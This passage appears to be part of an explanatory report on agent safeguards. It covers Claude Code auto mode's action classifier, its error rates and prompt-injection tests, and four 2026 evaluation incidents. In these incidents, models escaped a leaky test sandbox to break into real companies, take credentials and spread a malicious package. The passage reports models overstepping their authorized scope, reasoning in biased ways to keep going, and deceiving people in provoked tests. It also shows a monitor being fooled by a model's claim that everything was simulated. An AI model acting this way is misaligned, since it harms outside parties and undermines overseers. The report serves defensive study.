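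Sandboxes are also inconvenient because someone has to configure an exception for each job that needs network access or files elsewhere on the computer. Claude Code lets users grant exceptions as they work, which brings back the risk that they will approve one carelessly. Cowork's users are less likely to understand shell commands, so Anthropic runs Cowork's code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can access only the folders the user shares.

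### Auto mode

In March 2026, Anthropic added a mode in which a model replaces most of the prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how it sorts actions:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as file search, run without review. So do commands that the user's own narrow rules allow.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run without review, because developers can inspect and undo them later.
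3. A classifier reviews everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

Auto mode suspends rules broad enough to let the agent run any code, since they would bypass the classifier.

The classifier is a two-stage critic, originally built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The first stage gives a quick yes-or-no answer and leans toward blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about that action more carefully and makes the final decision.

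The classifier receives only the user's messages and the planner's tool calls, so like PlanGuard's isolated planner, it gets no tool results. Anthropic also removed the planner's explanations because they might lead the classifier to a bad decision, for example through a claim that the user had already agreed.

In one of Anthropic's examples, a user says "cancel my job", and the agent picks the job with the most similar name and tries to delete it. The classifier should block this because the user never identified that job. But the classifier doesn't receive the search results, so it can't check whether the agent found the job's name in a search or made it up. Anthropic accepts this loss of provenance because withholding the results improves protection against injection.

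A separate check scans tool results before the planner reads them and adds a warning if they seem to contain planted instructions. This resembles Maloyan and Namiot's D1, in which the model gets a warning but still makes the decision.

When the classifier blocks an action, the planner receives the reason and can look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Chrome, by contrast, asks the user to confirm certain actions, such as purchases.

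### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic tested the March version on three sets of actions. The first was 10,000 real tool calls by employees' agents, used to measure false alarms. The second was 52 real cases of an agent going beyond what the user had authorized, and the third was 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| Stage | False alarms on ordinary work | Missed cases of exceeding authority | Missed data leaks |
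|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but lets more of the dangerous actions through. The 17% figure is uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases. If it represents nine misses, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily authorized it to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic says auto mode is a clear improvement for people who had turned prompts off, but arguably a step backward for those who review every action carefully.

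The controlled study suggests that few people are in the second group. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This comparison is weaker than the controlled study because users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and the figures don't show how often the safety system flagged sessions in each mode.

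Tests by outside companies focused on attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic improved the classifier in response, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement carried over to attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen.

Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. But even with permission checks turned off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%. If that average covers the same three models, it represents two successes in 2,160 attempts, so there were almost no successful attacks for auto mode to prevent. The attackers had tuned the attacks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and didn't adapt them to auto mode.

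Shortly before auto mode became the default in Claude Code, Anthropic's Cat Wu said the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). Later in August, a security researcher publicly bypassed auto mode, and Anthropic replied that the behavior was working as designed (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page*). Auto mode remains a probabilistic defense, despite its perfect score in Trajectory Labs' tests.

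### Four tests that reached real systems

The incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026 happened in security tests, not in Claude Code. They show what can happen when developers tell a model about a limit but do not enforce it.

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar cases and reported three in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In September, it added a fourth in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, after a wider search of about 481 million transcripts that found no others as serious.

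All four incidents occurred in exercises built by Irregular, an outside partner. In each exercise, the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access.

| Model | What it did | How it treated the real systems |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and took credentials | Recognized that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
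| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's systems | Considered that the internet might be real, then concluded that it was simulated |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's application | Took the internet for a replica, but stopped when it realized the target was real |
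| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it tried and failed to abort the task | Almost always treated them as part of the exercise |

The models ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic adds to its released products, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do.

### A claim, an instruction and a closed connection

"You do not have internet access" describes the environment but doesn't forbid anything, and in these tests it was false. It may also have given the models a reason to treat real systems as simulated. Anthropic now asks testers to write an instruction instead, such as "You should not access the internet", and to state which targets are allowed. A model can follow that instruction even if someone has left the connection open.

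An instruction still works only if the model obeys it. Anthropic later built simulated exercises that could be solved only by going outside the stated limits, and ran them 150 times. Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into an outsider's system or deceiving a person, in 82% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs, respectively. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because another model was trying to provoke bad behavior. The newer models took these actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

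Closing a connection works regardless of what the model believes. Anthropic thinks none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. McKerchar's *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security firm Sophos, similarly treats the incidents disclosed by OpenAI and Anthropic mainly as failures of containment.

Containment can't solve the problem when a task needs the internet. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions online during one of the institute's tests, in which the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

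### What Anthropic concluded about the models

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning the fault lay mainly with the test setup rather than the models' conduct. It based this judgment largely on the models' written reasoning, in which they often called the internet a simulation. In September, it revised the judgment and said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs on that basis.

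Anthropic now identifies two faults in the models' conduct. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify continuing. The other is recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task.

The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Researchers restarted its run from particular points and edited the record to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions didn't change much. It stopped only when the evidence that the internet was real was unambiguous. When the researchers showed individual tool results to fresh copies of Mythos 5 without the earlier history, the copies were much more likely to recognize signs of a real system.

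Opus 4.7 responded better to information about its limits. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. This supports stating a task's scope clearly, at least for some models.

The internal model may have stopped its attack by chance, although the stop looked encouraging in July. When researchers reran the model from that point, it usually continued the attack.

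Anthropic found no sign that any of the models tried to hide their actions or pursue goals of their own. It couldn't identify a single cause of the biased reasoning. But Mythos 5's final training left out some exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, and Anthropic now calls that decision a mistake. It has agreed to give METR, an independent evaluation group, access to the transcripts and to its staff for a separate investigation.

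### Which checks would have caught them

Anthropic replayed three of the incidents through auto mode's classifier, which hadn't been running in the tests. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's. Three blocks in a row would also have alerted a user, so Anthropic believes auto mode would have stopped both attacks. The classifier would have blocked only 7% of the internal model's actions, possibly because the run looked like an ordinary security exercise, which its instructions allow.

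Another monitor, which reviews transcripts afterward, reads the model's reasoning as well as its actions. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it too accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. This is good evidence for hiding the planner's explanations from the classifier, as auto mode does, and a reason to worry about critics that read them, such as PlanGuard's verifier.

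Hiding the reasoning isn't always better, though. The same monitor caught the internal model's incident, probably only because the model had written that it was causing harm.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the tests had relied largely on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic paused the tests and added several others:

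- A classifier watches for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.
- High-risk security tests inside the company now run in stronger sandboxes.
- Outside testers must verify before each test that the sandbox is sealed, and must monitor the run as it happens.
- Testers should also confirm that the task is solvable, because a model that can't reach its intended target is more likely to look for another one.

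Anthropic also expanded the training exercises that teach models to accept legitimate obstacles. In an experiment, a version of Mythos 5 trained on more of these exercises showed less biased reasoning than the released version.

Some tests will still need internet access. When outside testers evaluate unreleased models, Anthropic plans to work with them to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that exceeds its permitted scope. Safety in those tests will again depend partly on a monitor's judgment.
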